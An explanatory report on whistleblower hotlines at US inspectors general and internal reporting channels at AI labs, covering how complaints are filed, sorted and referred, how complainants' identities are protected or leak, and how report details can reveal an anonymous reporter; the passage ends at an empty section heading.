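# Confidential Hotlines and Employee Disclosure Channels at Inspectors General and AI Labs

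## What a confidential reporting channel is and who runs one

A confidential reporting channel lets people inside an organisation report wrongdoing or danger to an office that knows who they are but promises to keep their identity secret. In the United States government, the main channels of this kind are the hotlines run by inspectors general (IGs), who audit federal agencies and investigate wrongdoing in them. "Hotline" here means the telephone line, web form and mailbox, as well as the staff who sort the reports. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now run their own channels, mostly under company policy.

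### Why insiders matter and why they keep quiet

Auditors work largely from records, which contain only what somebody chose to write down. Employees know about problems the records leave out, such as an inspection nobody carried out or an invoice a manager told them to pass. When Congress rewrote the civil service law in 1978, the Senate report on the bill said that wrongdoing in a vast bureaucracy is easy to hide "provided that no one summons the courage to disclose the truth". *Blowing The Whistle* (2011), a study by the Merit Systems Protection Board, the federal agency that hears civil servants' appeals, quotes this line. The Board surveyed 32 inspector general offices, and 24 replied. Most of their comments described employee disclosures as very important. One office ranked them first among its sources of information on fraud and waste, and another said its most significant work of the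 past year came from an anonymous whistleblower.

Much of what employees know never reaches an IG. In 2010 the Board surveyed more than 40,000 federal employees, and 11% said that in the past year they had personally seen, or had direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity in their agency. About a third of those people did not report it. Those who did mostly told a co-worker or their own supervisor, and only 5% of all those who had seen such activity went to their IG. A 1983 Board survey, later cited by GAO, the audit arm of Congress, found that 69% of employees who knew of misconduct had not reported it. Comparing the two figures is a poor way to measure progress, because the 2010 survey counted telling a co-worker as reporting.

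Employees stay silent partly because they fear exposure. Eighty percent of the 2010 respondents said it would be important to be able to report without disclosing their identity. Some also fear punishment, and 37% said the prospect of suspension, demotion or dismissal would affect their decision. But more of them, 54%, said they would weigh the belief that nothing would be done, which was also the reason employees gave most often for staying silent in 1983. The Merit Systems Protection Board concluded that agencies could encourage more reports by visibly acting on the ones they get. That seems right, but these are answers to a hypothetical question, and people find it easier to tell a surveyor that they doubt management than that they fear it.

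The fear has some basis. Among employees who had reported something and whose identity had come out, 36% said in 2010 that managers had punished or threatened them for it, compared with 37% in 1992. These figures reflect the perceptions of about 400 people, and the Board acknowledged that some of them may have mistaken an ordinary decision for revenge. The Board also asked IG offices, which run the hotlines, what they would advise someone they deeply cared about who was thinking of making a disclosure. Many would encourage it, and most added a warning about the consequences, especially retaliation. According to the Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination*, perceived reprisal for whistleblowing rose from 8.1% in 2010 to 14.3% in the Board's 2016 survey. This measure is broader than the one behind the 36% figure, so the two aren't comparable.

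### Inspectors general

Federal agencies had internal auditors and investigators before they had IGs, but the arrangement did not work well. In the 1970s congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, and weaknesses in the units that were supposed to catch it. Congress gave that department an IG in 1976 and extended the model to 12 bodies with the Inspector General Act of 1978. The Senate committee behind the Act wanted to remove the "inherent conflict of interest" that arose when the person in charge of a programme also controlled the people auditing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 statutory IGs, 63 of them under the 1978 Act.

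An IG works inside the agency but outside its chain of management. The IG's office (an OIG) hires its own staff, has direct access to the agency's records and can issue subpoenas. It reports both to the head of the agency and to Congress. The agency head cannot forbid an audit or investigation, with some exceptions for national security. The Secretary of Defense, for instance, may stop one that requires access to intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans, and the U.S. Code then requires the IG to tell Congress within 30 days. The IGs' independence has limits, since 30 of the 63 IGs under the Act, mostly at smaller bodies, are appointed by the head of the entity they oversee. The President appoints the other 33 with the Senate's consent.

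OIGs are fact finders that recommend corrective action and leave others to take it, according to the whistleblower guide from the House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds. An IG who confirms that a manager has endangered the public can tell the agency head and Congress, and can give prosecutors evidence of a crime, but cannot dismiss the manager or shut the programme down.

### Disclosures and retaliation complaints

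Employees bring two kinds of allegation to IGs. A disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger. A retaliation complaint is a claim that an employer punished someone for making a disclosure; the US military calls it a reprisal complaint. For example, a clerk at a veterans' hospital makes a disclosure when she reports that colleagues are falsifying patients' waiting times, a practice the IG for Veterans Affairs has investigated. If her supervisor then gives her a bad appraisal and she objects that it was punishment for her report, she is making a retaliation complaint. The investigator now has to find out who knew about her report, when they knew, and why she was given a bad appraisal.

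Either can succeed even when the other fails. The appraisal may be unlawful even if the waiting times turn out to be accurate, because the law protects an employee whose suspicion was reasonable but wrong.

An OIG generally does not have to investigate a disclosure or tell the person who made it what happened next. Federal contractors, members of the armed forces and intelligence employees often have to take retaliation complaints to an IG if they want to enforce their rights. Most other federal employees take theirs to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), a separate agency that pursues retaliation cases. OSC also accepts disclosures. When it decides that one deserves an investigation, it sends the allegations to the agency concerned and requires a report back. That agency's IG may then do the investigation.

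### Anonymous and confidential reporters

IGs distinguish confidential complainants from anonymous ones by whether the office knows who they are, although people use the two terms interchangeably. VA OIG's *Specific Reporting Requirements*, a set of answers for complainants at the Department of Veterans Affairs, describes a confidential complainant as "known only to the VAOIG" and an anonymous one as "unknown even to the VAOIG". The Denali Commission, a much smaller federal agency, uses nearly the same wording in *File A Confidential Complaint*. Complainants can also choose to let the office use their name.

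Reporters can stay anonymous only by never giving their names. *Reporting Tips*, from the National Archives' Office of Inspector General (NARA OIG), tells them, "We don't control anonymity, you do." A caller who gives a name can't become anonymous afterward, because the name goes in the case file. The office can still promise confidentiality, but the law allows an IG to reveal a name when an investigation makes that unavoidable.

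Suppose an accountant at the Department of Health and Human Services uses the hotline's web form to report anonymously that a contractor is billing twice for the same work. The investigators have no way to ask her which invoices she means, and she will never learn what they did. Then her manager guesses who wrote the report and demotes her. According to HHS-OIG's *Disclosing Your Identity*, the office cannot investigate an anonymous complaint as a retaliation complaint, so she has to come forward to get any help, and she may then have to persuade people that the first report was hers. If she had given her name in confidence, an investigator could have called her the next day to ask about the invoices.

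VA OIG therefore recommends confidential status as better for both sides. But confidentiality can limit an investigation, because some allegations cannot be put to anyone without revealing who made them. HHS-OIG warns that keeping a complainant's name within the office will hinder its review. According to *Do I need to disclose my identity?*, on the IGs' shared website, confidential status could even prevent an agency from taking any further action on the complaint.

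### What an employee may report

Section 407 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, where the 1978 Act's provision on employee complaints now sits, sets out what an IG may receive and investigate from an agency's staff:

- a violation of law, rules or regulations
- mismanagement
- gross waste of funds
- abuse of authority
- "a substantial and specific danger to the public health and safety"

The civil service law that protects most federal whistleblowers has almost the same list, except that there the mismanagement must be "gross".

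The categories above the danger category all concern people who broke a rule or misused money or power. An employee who reports a danger does not have to show that anyone did this, and only needs to point to a specific, serious hazard. Section 407 does not define "substantial" or "specific", but on their ordinary meaning the first excludes trivial risks and the second excludes general unease. An engineer who reports that a particular dam gate has failed its load tests would very probably qualify, while one who thinks the country neglects its dams would not.

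The employee also does not need proof. The Merit Systems Protection Board quotes a federal appeals court's test from *Lachance v. White* (1999), which applies to every category in the civil service list. Under that test, a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily find out must be able to reasonably reach the same conclusion. This matters as much for whether employees report as it does for the law, since the most common worry in the 2010 survey, at 74%, was having sufficient proof.

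Federal employees rarely have reason to use the danger category. Of those who had seen wrongdoing in 2010, fewer than 5% said the most serious case was someone tolerating a substantial and specific danger, while nearly 39% named waste from a badly managed programme. The IG system has therefore dealt mostly with money, and its record there may not show how it would handle a warning of catastrophe. Still, 97% of respondents said a threat to people's lives would be important in deciding whether to report wrongdoing.

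For AI, this neglected category matters most, because many of the harms people fear from the technology could happen without anyone breaking a law. A researcher at a lab might find that a model due for release next week gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and her managers might decide to release it anyway. The release may well be legal unless it breaches a safety commitment that a statute makes binding. If her employer has to take only reports of violations seriously, it could then ignore hers. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers in force since January 2026, addresses this by adopting a version of the danger test.

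The test fits some AI concerns better than others. The researcher's finding is about one model and one kind of misuse, and a reasonable outsider could be alarmed by her results. A colleague who believes that the whole race to build more powerful systems is reckless would find the test harder to meet, even if he is right, because he can't point to a particular event and disinterested observers disagree with each other.

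### How a lab's channel differs from an IG's hotline

An IG's hotline is based in statute, and the office that runs it is outside the agency's management. A lab's channel belongs to the company. Some new laws now affect it, but the company's leaders largely decide who reads the reports and what happens to them, and a report may be about those leaders' own decisions. The Senate committee described this conflict of interest in 1978. A lab's channel is structured more like the internal units that IGs replaced than like an IG's office.

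A lab also has no equivalent of Congress, an outside body entitled to hear about serious problems even if management objects. The lab writes the contracts its employees sign, and until 2024 OpenAI used agreements that kept former staff from criticising the company.

A lab's internal channel can sometimes lead to action faster than an IG can. An IG can only make recommendations, and an agency head who disagrees can decline to follow them. A lab's chief executive who believes a report can stop a release the same day. The company's own channel may be the quickest route to a remedy when managers would want to know about a problem, but it is less likely to help when they already know.

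## How an inspector general hotline receives and sorts complaints

The Department of Defense (DoD) has one of the busiest inspector general hotlines in the federal government. Its binding department-wide instruction, *DoD Hotline Program* (2017), covers how staff receive a complaint, how quickly they must pass it on, who may look into it and when the answer is due.

Suppose a civilian mechanic at an Air Force depot discovers that her supervisor has been signing off on cargo aircraft brake inspections that nobody carried out. She doesn't trust the depot's managers to deal with it, so she contacts the DoD Hotline, which she can do without going through her supervisors.

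### Filing the complaint

The mechanic can fill in a web form or send a fax or a letter. Staff also answer telephone calls, but they don't accept complaints by email. Patrick Gookin, then the hotline's director, told Federal News Network (2015) that people who sent a free-form letter might leave out something essential, which staff then had to get by emailing back and forth. The form asks who, what, when, where, how and why, and opens with a notice of what the office can and cannot do for the complainant.

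The answers to these questions help the investigator complete the standard report required when a DoD case is closed. The report gives the name and organisation of the accused, the date and place of the violation, and the law, rule or regulation broken. The mechanic could help by supplying tail numbers, dates and copies of the inspection sheets.

Short fields suit a familiar kind of complaint, but someone with a less familiar worry may not know which box it belongs in. The Energy Department's form, on the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Hotline* page, deals with this by dividing the complaint into steps, including one for a narrative and another for what else the complainant is doing about the problem. After the Justice Department's inspector general introduced online forms, people could still complain by fax, email and post, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual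 Report to Congress* (2010).

Hotlines also have to sort phone calls. The DoD Hotline used to get many calls about employees' pay, which the IG is generally not allowed to handle. Gookin told Federal News Network that calls reaching his staff fell by 60% on the day an automated menu began transferring those callers to the pay office. A similar menu at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) hotline sends people who have lost a Medicare card to Medicare's call centre.

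An office short of staff can also hire contractors to answer the phone. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, at first recommended against this, arguing that whistleblowers are already reluctant to open up, and more so to a contractor who doesn't know the agency's programmes. POGO revised its position in a 2009 letter to the chair of CIGIE, the IGs' coordinating council. It still preferred to keep intake in-house, but accepted that some offices receive so many irrelevant tips that writing them all down takes employees away from investigating the good ones. POGO concluded that contractors could answer phones and transcribe tips, but that only federal employees should decide which complaints come first.

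Receiving complaints is hard to separate from sorting them in practice, because an operator who condenses a long call into a paragraph decides what the person setting priorities will see. A web form avoids this problem because the complainant's own words reach the employee who sorts complaints.

The mechanic can leave her name off the form, but at DoD doing so can get her complaint dismissed. The hotline's director may dismiss a complaint if the complainant doesn't respond to requests for necessary information. That rule seems to be meant for named complainants who stop answering, but if the mechanic's anonymous form lacks the tail numbers, the hotline can't ask her for them. The director may also dismiss a complaint if the complainant won't let the hotline share her name with anyone outside it and the inquiry can't go ahead without it.

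### Deciding whether to open a case

Hotline staff have to determine whether a complaint is theirs to handle. The DoD Hotline does not look into complaints unrelated to the department and generally turns away those for which the law provides another channel. The civilian hotline at HHS works the same way. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Before You Submit* directs employees who allege racial discrimination to their agency's equal employment officer, and those who allege prohibited personnel practices to the Office of Special Counsel.

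Staff then judge whether the complaint deserves an inquiry, but they don't yet have to decide whether it is true. The Department of Defense's instruction lets the director dismiss a complaint that is too old to be worth the expense, contains false statements, repeats an already investigated matter without adding new evidence, or is impossible to understand. The director can also dismiss a complaint for abusive language, unless the matter is serious enough to outweigh it.

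A more troubling ground for dismissal is that the facts alleged, even if true, would not violate any law, rule or regulation. This is sensible for most complaints, since an inquiry into lawful conduct would waste time, but under the same instruction the hotline must also receive reports of substantial and specific dangers, which need not involve a broken rule. The director's closing report likewise has a space for the rule violated but none for a hazard.

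The mechanic's complaint is safe from dismissal here because falsifying an inspection record breaks rules. If she had instead reported that the approved inspection method misses a kind of crack, the director could have dismissed her complaint, even though it might matter more.

### How quickly the case moves

Once staff open a case, its priority determines how soon they must refer it to whoever will handle it.

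| Priority class | Typical matter | Deadline for referral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, emergency | Immediate threat to life, property or national security | Staff work on nothing else until the proper authority has the case |
| 1, expedited | Danger to public health or safety | 1 working day |
| 2, prompt | Whistleblower reprisal, misconduct by senior officials | 3 working days |
| 3, routine | Other matters | 10 working days |

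The mechanic's complaint would probably be an expedited case. If she reported that one of the aircraft was due to take off that afternoon, it would be an emergency.

These deadlines apply only to the referral. The people who receive the case then have six months to report back, or a year for a criminal investigation or an audit, and they can ask for more time in writing. In an emergency, the hotline also sets a date for initial feedback. The instruction has no equivalent for expedited cases, so the Air Force could learn about the brakes within a day and still take six months to report its findings without breaking the rules.

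Hotlines have sorted complaints faster than investigators have resolved them. As late as 2014, lower-priority reports to the DoD Hotline could wait several months before investigators saw them, according to Federal News Network. Staff had cleared the backlog by March 2015. HHS cut its average processing time from about six months to under 30 days. Gookin said speed matters because a prompt referral can stop ongoing wrongdoing, and because evidence goes stale while a complaint waits.

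GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2019) reports that the DoD IG met its goals for referring complaints on time in fiscal 2018, but about 85% of its investigations of reprisal and senior-official misconduct ran past their deadlines. The military services' own IGs were supposed to notify the DoD IG of reprisal allegations within 10 days, but their average times ranged from 17 to 84 days. GAO recommended improvements, and the DoD IG agreed. As of March 2025, the department had not finished a new instruction on senior-official investigations, which it promised to complete by that September.

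### Who looks into it

The DoD IG's own staff investigate some complaints, especially those about senior officials or reprisal, and hotline staff must report fraud allegations to criminal investigators. A complaint can also lead to an audit. In mid-2025, for example, the IG's auditors issued a report on hotline allegations about a defence cooperation agreement with Kuwait.

Most other cases go to the part of the department that the complaint concerns. The hotline would send the mechanic's complaint to the Air Force's hotline coordinator, who would assign it to an organisation within the Air Force. The coordinator must be a government employee or a service member. If the hotline refers a case "for action", the Air Force must inquire and report back. If it refers a case "for information", the coordinator decides whether an inquiry is worthwhile, and must report back only if an inquiry substantiates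 an allegation. The hotline may therefore never learn why a coordinator dropped a complaint.

Referral sends the complaint back to the management structure it came from, though not to the accused person. The Department of Defense's instruction requires the investigator to be outside the immediate chain of command of both the complainant and the accused, or at least one organisation higher in that chain. Under the second option, the command above the depot could investigate the mechanic's supervisor. If that command had been pressing the depot to return aircraft faster, it would be investigating the effects of its own orders.

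There are still good reasons to refer cases. The Air Force has people who understand aircraft brakes and managers who can ground a plane, whereas an IG can only recommend grounding it. Hotline staff also read each completed report to check whether it dealt with every part of the complaint and whether managers took suitable action, and they tell the coordinator about any deficiencies. Review teams later re-examine the files of cases that closed 12 to 18 months earlier. These checks probably catch careless work better than slanted inquiries, because the reviewers mostly read a file that the investigating organisation put together. The review procedure doesn't include asking the mechanic whether the inquiry covered what she reported.

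The investigator must find each allegation either "substantiated" or "not substantiated", and can choose "substantiated" only if the evidence shows that the allegation is more likely true than not. A finding of "not substantiated" can therefore mean either that the investigator disproved the allegation or that the evidence was evenly balanced.

HHS also passes on much of what it receives. According to *HHS OIG's Hotline Program*, an undated page from a compliance firm, the IG sent about a third of complaints to its own field offices and slightly under half to the agency that runs Medicare, where staff and claims contractors handled them. Referring complaints to the agency is less of a conflict than it would be at DoD, because many complaints to HHS concern outsiders such as hospitals and nursing homes.

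### How many contacts become cases

The best recent figures come from a fact sheet by the DoW Office of Inspector General (2026), the DoD IG's name since the department adopted the name Department of War. The hotline received 22,341 contacts, and staff referred 9,609 cases within the office or to the department for action. The fact sheet doesn't state the period covered, but the figures appear to be for fiscal 2025.

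About 430 of every 1,000 contacts became cases. The office counts any communication with the hotline as a contact, so the other 570 were not necessarily all rejected complaints. They may include questions, repeat calls about the same problem and matters for other agencies. The sheet does not break them down.

The proportion may not have changed much. Air Force Times' *Pentagon recovered millions from contractors using tip line, report shows* (2022) reported more than 8,000 allegations and 3,485 new cases for the six months to March 2022, or at most 436 new cases per 1,000 allegations. The volume has grown from the full fiscal year 2018, when GAO counted just over 12,000 contacts. Some of that growth could come from a difference in counting, because GAO described its figure as contacts from potential whistleblowers, while the 2022 figure is for allegations.

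Personal misconduct and ethics made up 31% of the allegations in the referred cases, and personnel matters made up 22%. Another 15% involved whistleblower reprisal or attempts to stop service members from talking to Congress or an IG. Procurement accounted for 10% and criminal allegations for 7%. The sheet has no separate category for danger to health or safety, so it doesn't show how often people use the hotline for warnings like the mechanic's.

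There are no public figures for the next step, the number of cases that investigators substantiated. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) and *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), which together cover fiscal 2025, have no section on the hotline. The law requires these reports to include convictions, substantiated misconduct by senior officials and instances of retaliation, but it does not list hotline complaints or their outcomes. The online summary of the next report, the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026), has no hotline total either.

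The reports do include the 31 administrative investigations that the IG's own staff completed in fiscal 2025. That is about 1.4 for every 1,000 contacts, although some will have begun in earlier years and some may not have started with the hotline. The staff finished 16 of the investigations between April and September 2025 and substantiated allegations in three. One was a reprisal case against Honeywell, and the other two involved officers who had restricted service members' communications. The staff substantiated no allegations in the three investigations of senior officials.

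That rate, about 19%, is not a sound estimate for the 430 cases, because the 16 investigations were of a few unusual kinds and the military services and defence agencies handle most of the rest. Organisations have to report the result of every action case, so the hotline should have the missing figure, and publishing it would show whether referral works.

The Department of Veterans Affairs hotline is busier still. Its staff sorted more than 17,000 contacts in the six months to March 2025, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's podcast, *Veteran Oversight Now*. The IG's investigators opened 256 cases in the same period, though some may not have come through the hotline. That is at most about 15 cases per 1,000 contacts, but the figure isn't comparable with DoD's 430 because DoD counts any complaint that needs further inquiry as a "case", whoever conducts the inquiry.

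### What the complainant learns

The mechanic may hear nothing back. The DoD Hotline does not answer requests for information from the public, which under its instruction includes complainants, but she can request the records under the Freedom of Information Act. An archived version of the HHS Office of Inspector General's *OIG Hotline Operations Home* similarly promises a reply only where the law requires one, citing the volume of submissions.

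An inspector general can generally set aside an employee's complaint without breaking the law, because the Inspector General Act says an IG "may" receive and investigate such complaints. In a statute, "may" normally grants a power, while "shall", which the Act uses for the IG's twice-yearly reports to Congress, imposes a duty. DoD's deadlines for handling complaints come from the department's own instruction, which gives the employee no means to enforce them. There are exceptions, mostly for retaliation complaints. An employee can also go to the Office of Special Counsel, whose referrals the agency must answer.

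Most agencies' inspectors general have to designate a whistleblower protection coordinator, whom employees can ask how the office handles disclosures before they file a complaint. According to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, many of these coordinators will talk to an employee in confidence, though they can't give legal advice.

### Whether IGs should have this much freedom

The main argument for letting IGs choose which complaints to investigate is that their capacity is limited. If they had to investigate everything, the mechanic's report about the brakes would compete for investigators with thousands of personnel disputes and with repeat complaints about matters the office had already settled. The pressure on capacity is also growing. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* found that IG offices at cabinet departments were issuing fewer audits and investigations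 after President Trump's first year back in office, and that three of them had lost at least a quarter of their staff.

Critics reply that an IG can misuse the same freedom. *Inspectors General*, a guide from Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), warns that an IG may ignore a disclosure, investigate only a trivial part of it, investigate the whistleblower instead, or take so long that the final report no longer matters. Investigating only a trivial part is perhaps the hardest of these to detect. An investigator could confirm that the mechanic's supervisor had filled in forms improperly, recommend a reprimand and close the case as substantiated, without anyone asking how many aircraft were flying with unchecked brakes.

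PEER describes one investigation that lasted four years and produced four criminal referrals, all of which prosecutors rejected, before it ended without finding any specific misconduct. PEER campaigns on behalf of public employees and doesn't name the case in its guide, so the example is weak evidence of how often such investigations happen. PEER's complaint about delay has better support, because GAO found that most of the DoD IG's reprisal and senior-official investigations were late.

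Hotlines have good reason to choose which complaints to investigate, since no office could pursue 22,000 contacts a year and some plainly don't deserve it. That discretion is a much weaker reason for not telling complainants what happened. Staff already record whether they opened a case and how it ended, so sending a one-line notice to complainants who left an address would take little work, and it need not reveal anything about the accused. If a hotline never replies, employees may also go on believing that nothing will be done, even when it has acted on their reports.

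## How a complainant's identity is protected and how it leaks

Under section 407(b) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, an IG who receives an employee's complaint may not reveal the employee's identity without consent, unless the IG determines that doing so is "unavoidable during the course of the investigation". This rule protects the mechanic at the Air Force depot if she gives the hotline her name in confidence.

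The section does not define "unavoidable". An office can always avoid naming a complainant by closing the case, so the word must mean unavoidable if the inquiry is to continue. Suppose the mechanic's supervisor insists that he did the brake inspections alone on a night shift. If door records show that he was never in the hangar, the investigator does not need to name the mechanic. If only her account contradicts his, the office may have to choose between naming her and dropping the allegation. The IG, who also wants the investigation to succeed, makes that choice.

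### Who decides, and whether she gets a warning

At the Department of Defense, the hotline's director or deputy director can make the decision. The department's 2017 instruction adds grounds for disclosure that are not in section 407. Staff may reveal a complainant's name in an emergency, when they transfer the matter to another agency's IG, or when a "proper authority" permits it. They may also reveal it if the complainant has let it be known outside the IG's office that she complained, which, read literally, could include confiding in a colleague.

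Complainants may not realise how many exceptions to confidentiality there are. The current web notice, DoW OIG's *DoD Hotline*, lists only consent and the IG's determination that revealing the name is unavoidable. An archived 2016 notice from the DoD Hotline was more explicit, stating that the office could not guarantee confidentiality. It gave a specific danger to health or safety as an example of when the director might reveal a name, so people who report safety hazards have a weaker promise of confidentiality than people who report billing fraud.

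According to the 2016 notice, a complainant who agrees to share her name agrees to let the assigned investigator know it, and that investigator may work outside the hotline. In the mechanic's case, the investigator could belong to the command above her depot.

Section 407 does not require anyone to warn the mechanic before her name comes out. When the hotline transfers a case to the police or another authority outside the department, DoD's instruction requires staff to notify her where her name went and why. They can withhold the notice if it might endanger someone or compromise an investigation, and the instruction does not require them to send it before the transfer. GAO found in 2019 that Army and Marine Corps guidance included a promise to notify complainants if it became necessary to name them without consent. EU law generally requires a warning first. An early warning is more useful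 because the mechanic could then point the investigator to another witness, or at least talk to a lawyer before her supervisor finds out.

Section 407 forbids managers to punish a complainant for complaining, but it gives her no remedy against the IG if its staff break the promise of confidentiality and reveal her name. The Privacy Act, which covers government records, allows people to sue over some wilful disclosures, but that is little help when an employee has sent a file to the wrong address by mistake.

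### The stricter rule at the Office of Special Counsel

The mechanic could take her report to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) instead. Under 5 U.S.C. § 1213(h), the Special Counsel may name her without her consent only if it is necessary because of an imminent danger to public health or safety or an imminent violation of criminal law. The needs of an investigation are not grounds for naming her. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds concludes that IGs generally have more discretion to reveal a name than OSC does.

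The difference partly reflects the two offices' work, since OSC mostly passes disclosures on and leaves the agency to question witnesses. OSC's promise is close to absolute for an employee who reports waste. It is weaker for the mechanic, because an aircraft with unchecked brakes might well be an imminent danger. Even then, the Special Counsel could name her only after finding it necessary, and passing on the tail numbers would usually be enough.

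The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (OSC) says in *Confidentiality & Anonymity When Filing a Disclosure Claim* that it will try to contact a whistleblower if it has to reveal her identity. It also requires her to give her name, and if she doesn't, it sends her disclosure to the inspector general of the agency concerned and takes no further action.

Section 420 of title 5 of the U.S. Code separately covers reports made through an IG's website. It requires each IG to put a link for reporting fraud, waste and abuse on the office's homepage, and forbids the office to demand personal details from people who use it. It has the same exception as section 407 for unavoidable disclosures, but it protects anyone who reports through the website, whereas section 407(b) protects only employees. As the two sections are worded, a contractor's accountant who telephones the hotline has neither protection. DoD's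 instruction, however, covers anyone who provides information to DoD's own hotline.

### How offices keep a name out of sight

Most of the protection comes from routine office work. GAO's 2019 review describes the steps at DoD. Hotline staff ask the complainant whether they may share her name outside the hotline and record her answer. If she refuses, staff remove whatever identifies her from the referral, and someone checks that they have done so before it goes out. Under Air Force guidance, hotline staff then pass messages between her and the investigator, so the investigator can question her without learning who she is.

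Interviews are riskier, because colleagues notice who gets called in. DoD's policy tells investigators to take care when contacting a complainant, especially at work. Investigators can protect the mechanic by interviewing everyone on her shift and asking the same questions. Similarly, when a complainant's testimony is needed, the Navy's guidance is to name her as a witness and not as the person who complained.

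Under the Department of Defense's instruction, hotlines should avoid sharing offices with other staff where possible, and should choose places where visitors will not be conspicuous. A warning on one DoD OIG hotline file from 2021, which the watchdog group American Oversight has published, limits access to people who need the file to respond to the IG and forbids them to let subjects or witnesses read it.

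An IG can also hide a complaint by investigating it as part of a broader audit. If auditors examine brake inspection records at every depot, the mechanic's supervisor has no particular reason to think anyone reported him. But an audit can take a year, and the aircraft may be flying this week.

### What GAO found when it checked

For a March 2019 report ordered by Congress, GAO tested how well these safeguards worked. It compared the written policies of the DoD IG and the military services' IGs with the department's rules, and reviewed the security of their computer systems. It also surveyed all 108 DoD IG employees who directly handled whistleblower cases, and 86 replied.

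Between 2016 and 2018, employees in all of these IG offices could open whistleblower records they had no need to see. At the DoD IG, some could find restricted records through an ordinary intranet search, and people who had left the hotline and investigation units could still open another 946 folders. DoD IG staff had known since 2012 that their system lacked controls between units. The Air Force's system let users from other parts of the department see complainants' identities, and it let its support contractor view cases about the contractor's own employees.

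The written guidance also had gaps. The DoD IG's manual for investigating its own staff had no instruction to keep the complainant's name out of interviews with the accused or the notice informing them of the case. Some officials said they left the name out of both anyway. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps guidance omitted DoD's conditions for naming a complainant without consent.

How often names leaked is harder to establish. The DoD IG counted eight confirmed breaches of confidentiality in fiscal years 2013 to 2018, or about one for every 12,000 contacts, and the Army IG counted six. Officials at the other services' IGs knew of no confirmed breaches, but their systems could not track them. In the survey, 15 of the 86 employees said they knew of at least one case since June 2017 in which a colleague had avoidably revealed a source to someone with no need to know, and nine of them knew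 of more than one. Several may have been remembering the same incident, so their answers can't be added up. But the answers cover only about a year, so the eight confirmed breaches in six years are probably not the full total. The most common mistake was sending material to the wrong official or agency.

The survey also asked employees, who handled whistleblowers' names as part of their job, about reporting misconduct inside their own office. Nine of the 86 had considered reporting it but decided against it, at least partly because they feared their identity would come out.

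The DoD IG replied that there was no evidence that anyone without a need to know had opened the records, and that only three of its offices had access. GAO answered that the IG's information did not show that access was limited to those offices in every instance, and that the IG had not provided evidence that staff had thoroughly investigated each instance. The IG's reply is a fair objection to treating an open folder as a leak, but it is less convincing as reassurance, because an office that hasn't checked who opened a folder would also have no evidence of misuse. The IG had asked criminal investigators to find out who had opened the 946 folders.

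GAO made 12 recommendations, and the IGs accepted them all. GAO has since closed the 11 about confidentiality or access to records as implemented, and the one about delays is still open. In July 2021, the DoD IG switched to a new case system in which access depends on a user's unit and role. The Air Force can now block individual users from a case if they are its subject or have a relationship with the complainant. The Navy disables accounts after 30 days without use.

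GAO can count a recommendation as "implemented" even when no new protection has taken effect. It had asked the DoD IG to consider interim protections while the new system was being built. The IG's staff drafted two procedures but never approved them, and GAO closed the recommendation because they had considered the matter. Most of the other closures rest on new policies, manuals and system designs. These should make accidental access less likely, but GAO's updates include no new staff survey to show whether fewer names leak.

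### Less room for anonymity at the Pentagon

A complainant who distrusts these safeguards can withhold her name, but the Pentagon has been narrowing that option. In September 2025 its head, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo on IG complaints. Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025) reported that the memo called for procedures to "identify and manage" people who file repeated complaints that are frivolous or lack credible evidence. AP's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog* described it more broadly, as an order to the IG to identify everyone who complains. Defense One (2025) described it as guidance to the secretaries of the military services, and noted that tracking repeat complainants is a problem when hotlines are anonymous.

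The Army has decided to end anonymous complaints to its equal opportunity officials, though they will keep names confidential in most cases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Army scraps anonymous harassment complaints after Hegseth protests weaponization*. In October 2026, Hegseth announced a policy that sharply limits anonymous reports to the IG and requires complaints to meet a credibility standard, according to J News Network's *Hegseth orders Pentagon overhaul of inspector-general complaint rules* (2026). A month earlier, the DoD Hotline still told people on its website that they did not have to identify themselves. Section 420 seems to protect that choice for anyone who uses the website link, regardless of the department's policy.

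The Pentagon justifies these changes by saying that commanders face a flood of frivolous complaints. Requiring names would probably discourage some of them. It would also make every complainant depend on confidentiality rules that have exceptions.

### How the content gives someone away

A report can identify its author even if the office never reveals her name. In an invented example, managers at an AI lab delete a worrying test result from a model's safety file before releasing the model. Two hundred employees can open the file. Twelve people attended the meeting where the managers decided to delete the result, and three of them objected. One of the objectors reports the deletion anonymously.

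| What her report mentions | People who could have written it | Chance that a random guess is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The deleted result | 200 | 0.5% |
| What the managers said at the meeting | 12 | About 8% |
| Her own objection | 3 | About 33% |

Information theory can measure how much each detail helps to identify her. Picking one person out of 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the group in half. Mentioning the meeting reveals 4.1 bits, and mentioning the objection reveals another 2. That leaves 1.6 bits, so one or two more details could identify her, such as a reference to an email that only she and one other objector received.

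The figures hold only if everyone at the meeting could open the file and nobody talked about it afterwards. If the twelve told their colleagues, many more people could have written the report. An angry manager may not consider that, and he can retaliate without being certain who wrote it. He could move all three objectors to other work, or punish the wrong one.

An investigator could leave the meeting out when questioning managers, which would make the author one of 200 possible sources again. But the meeting is the best evidence that the managers deleted the result deliberately, and the details that prove a case are often known to only a few people. The investigator could instead get the same facts elsewhere, for example by asking for the minutes and safety files of the last five releases. The deletion would then appear in the lab's own records, and he could ask about it without relying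 on anything she wrote.

Rules about names don't address this problem well. DoD's instruction forbids hotline staff to forward a complaint that "clearly identifies" its source, unless an exception applies. A complaint that could have come from any of three people arguably doesn't clearly identify its source. The military services' guidance also allows staff to summarise a complaint or remove details, but staff have to recognise which details could identify the complainant. A hotline employee in another city may delete the mechanic's name and job title but leave in a remark that her supervisor made to only two people.

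### Two-way anonymous mailboxes

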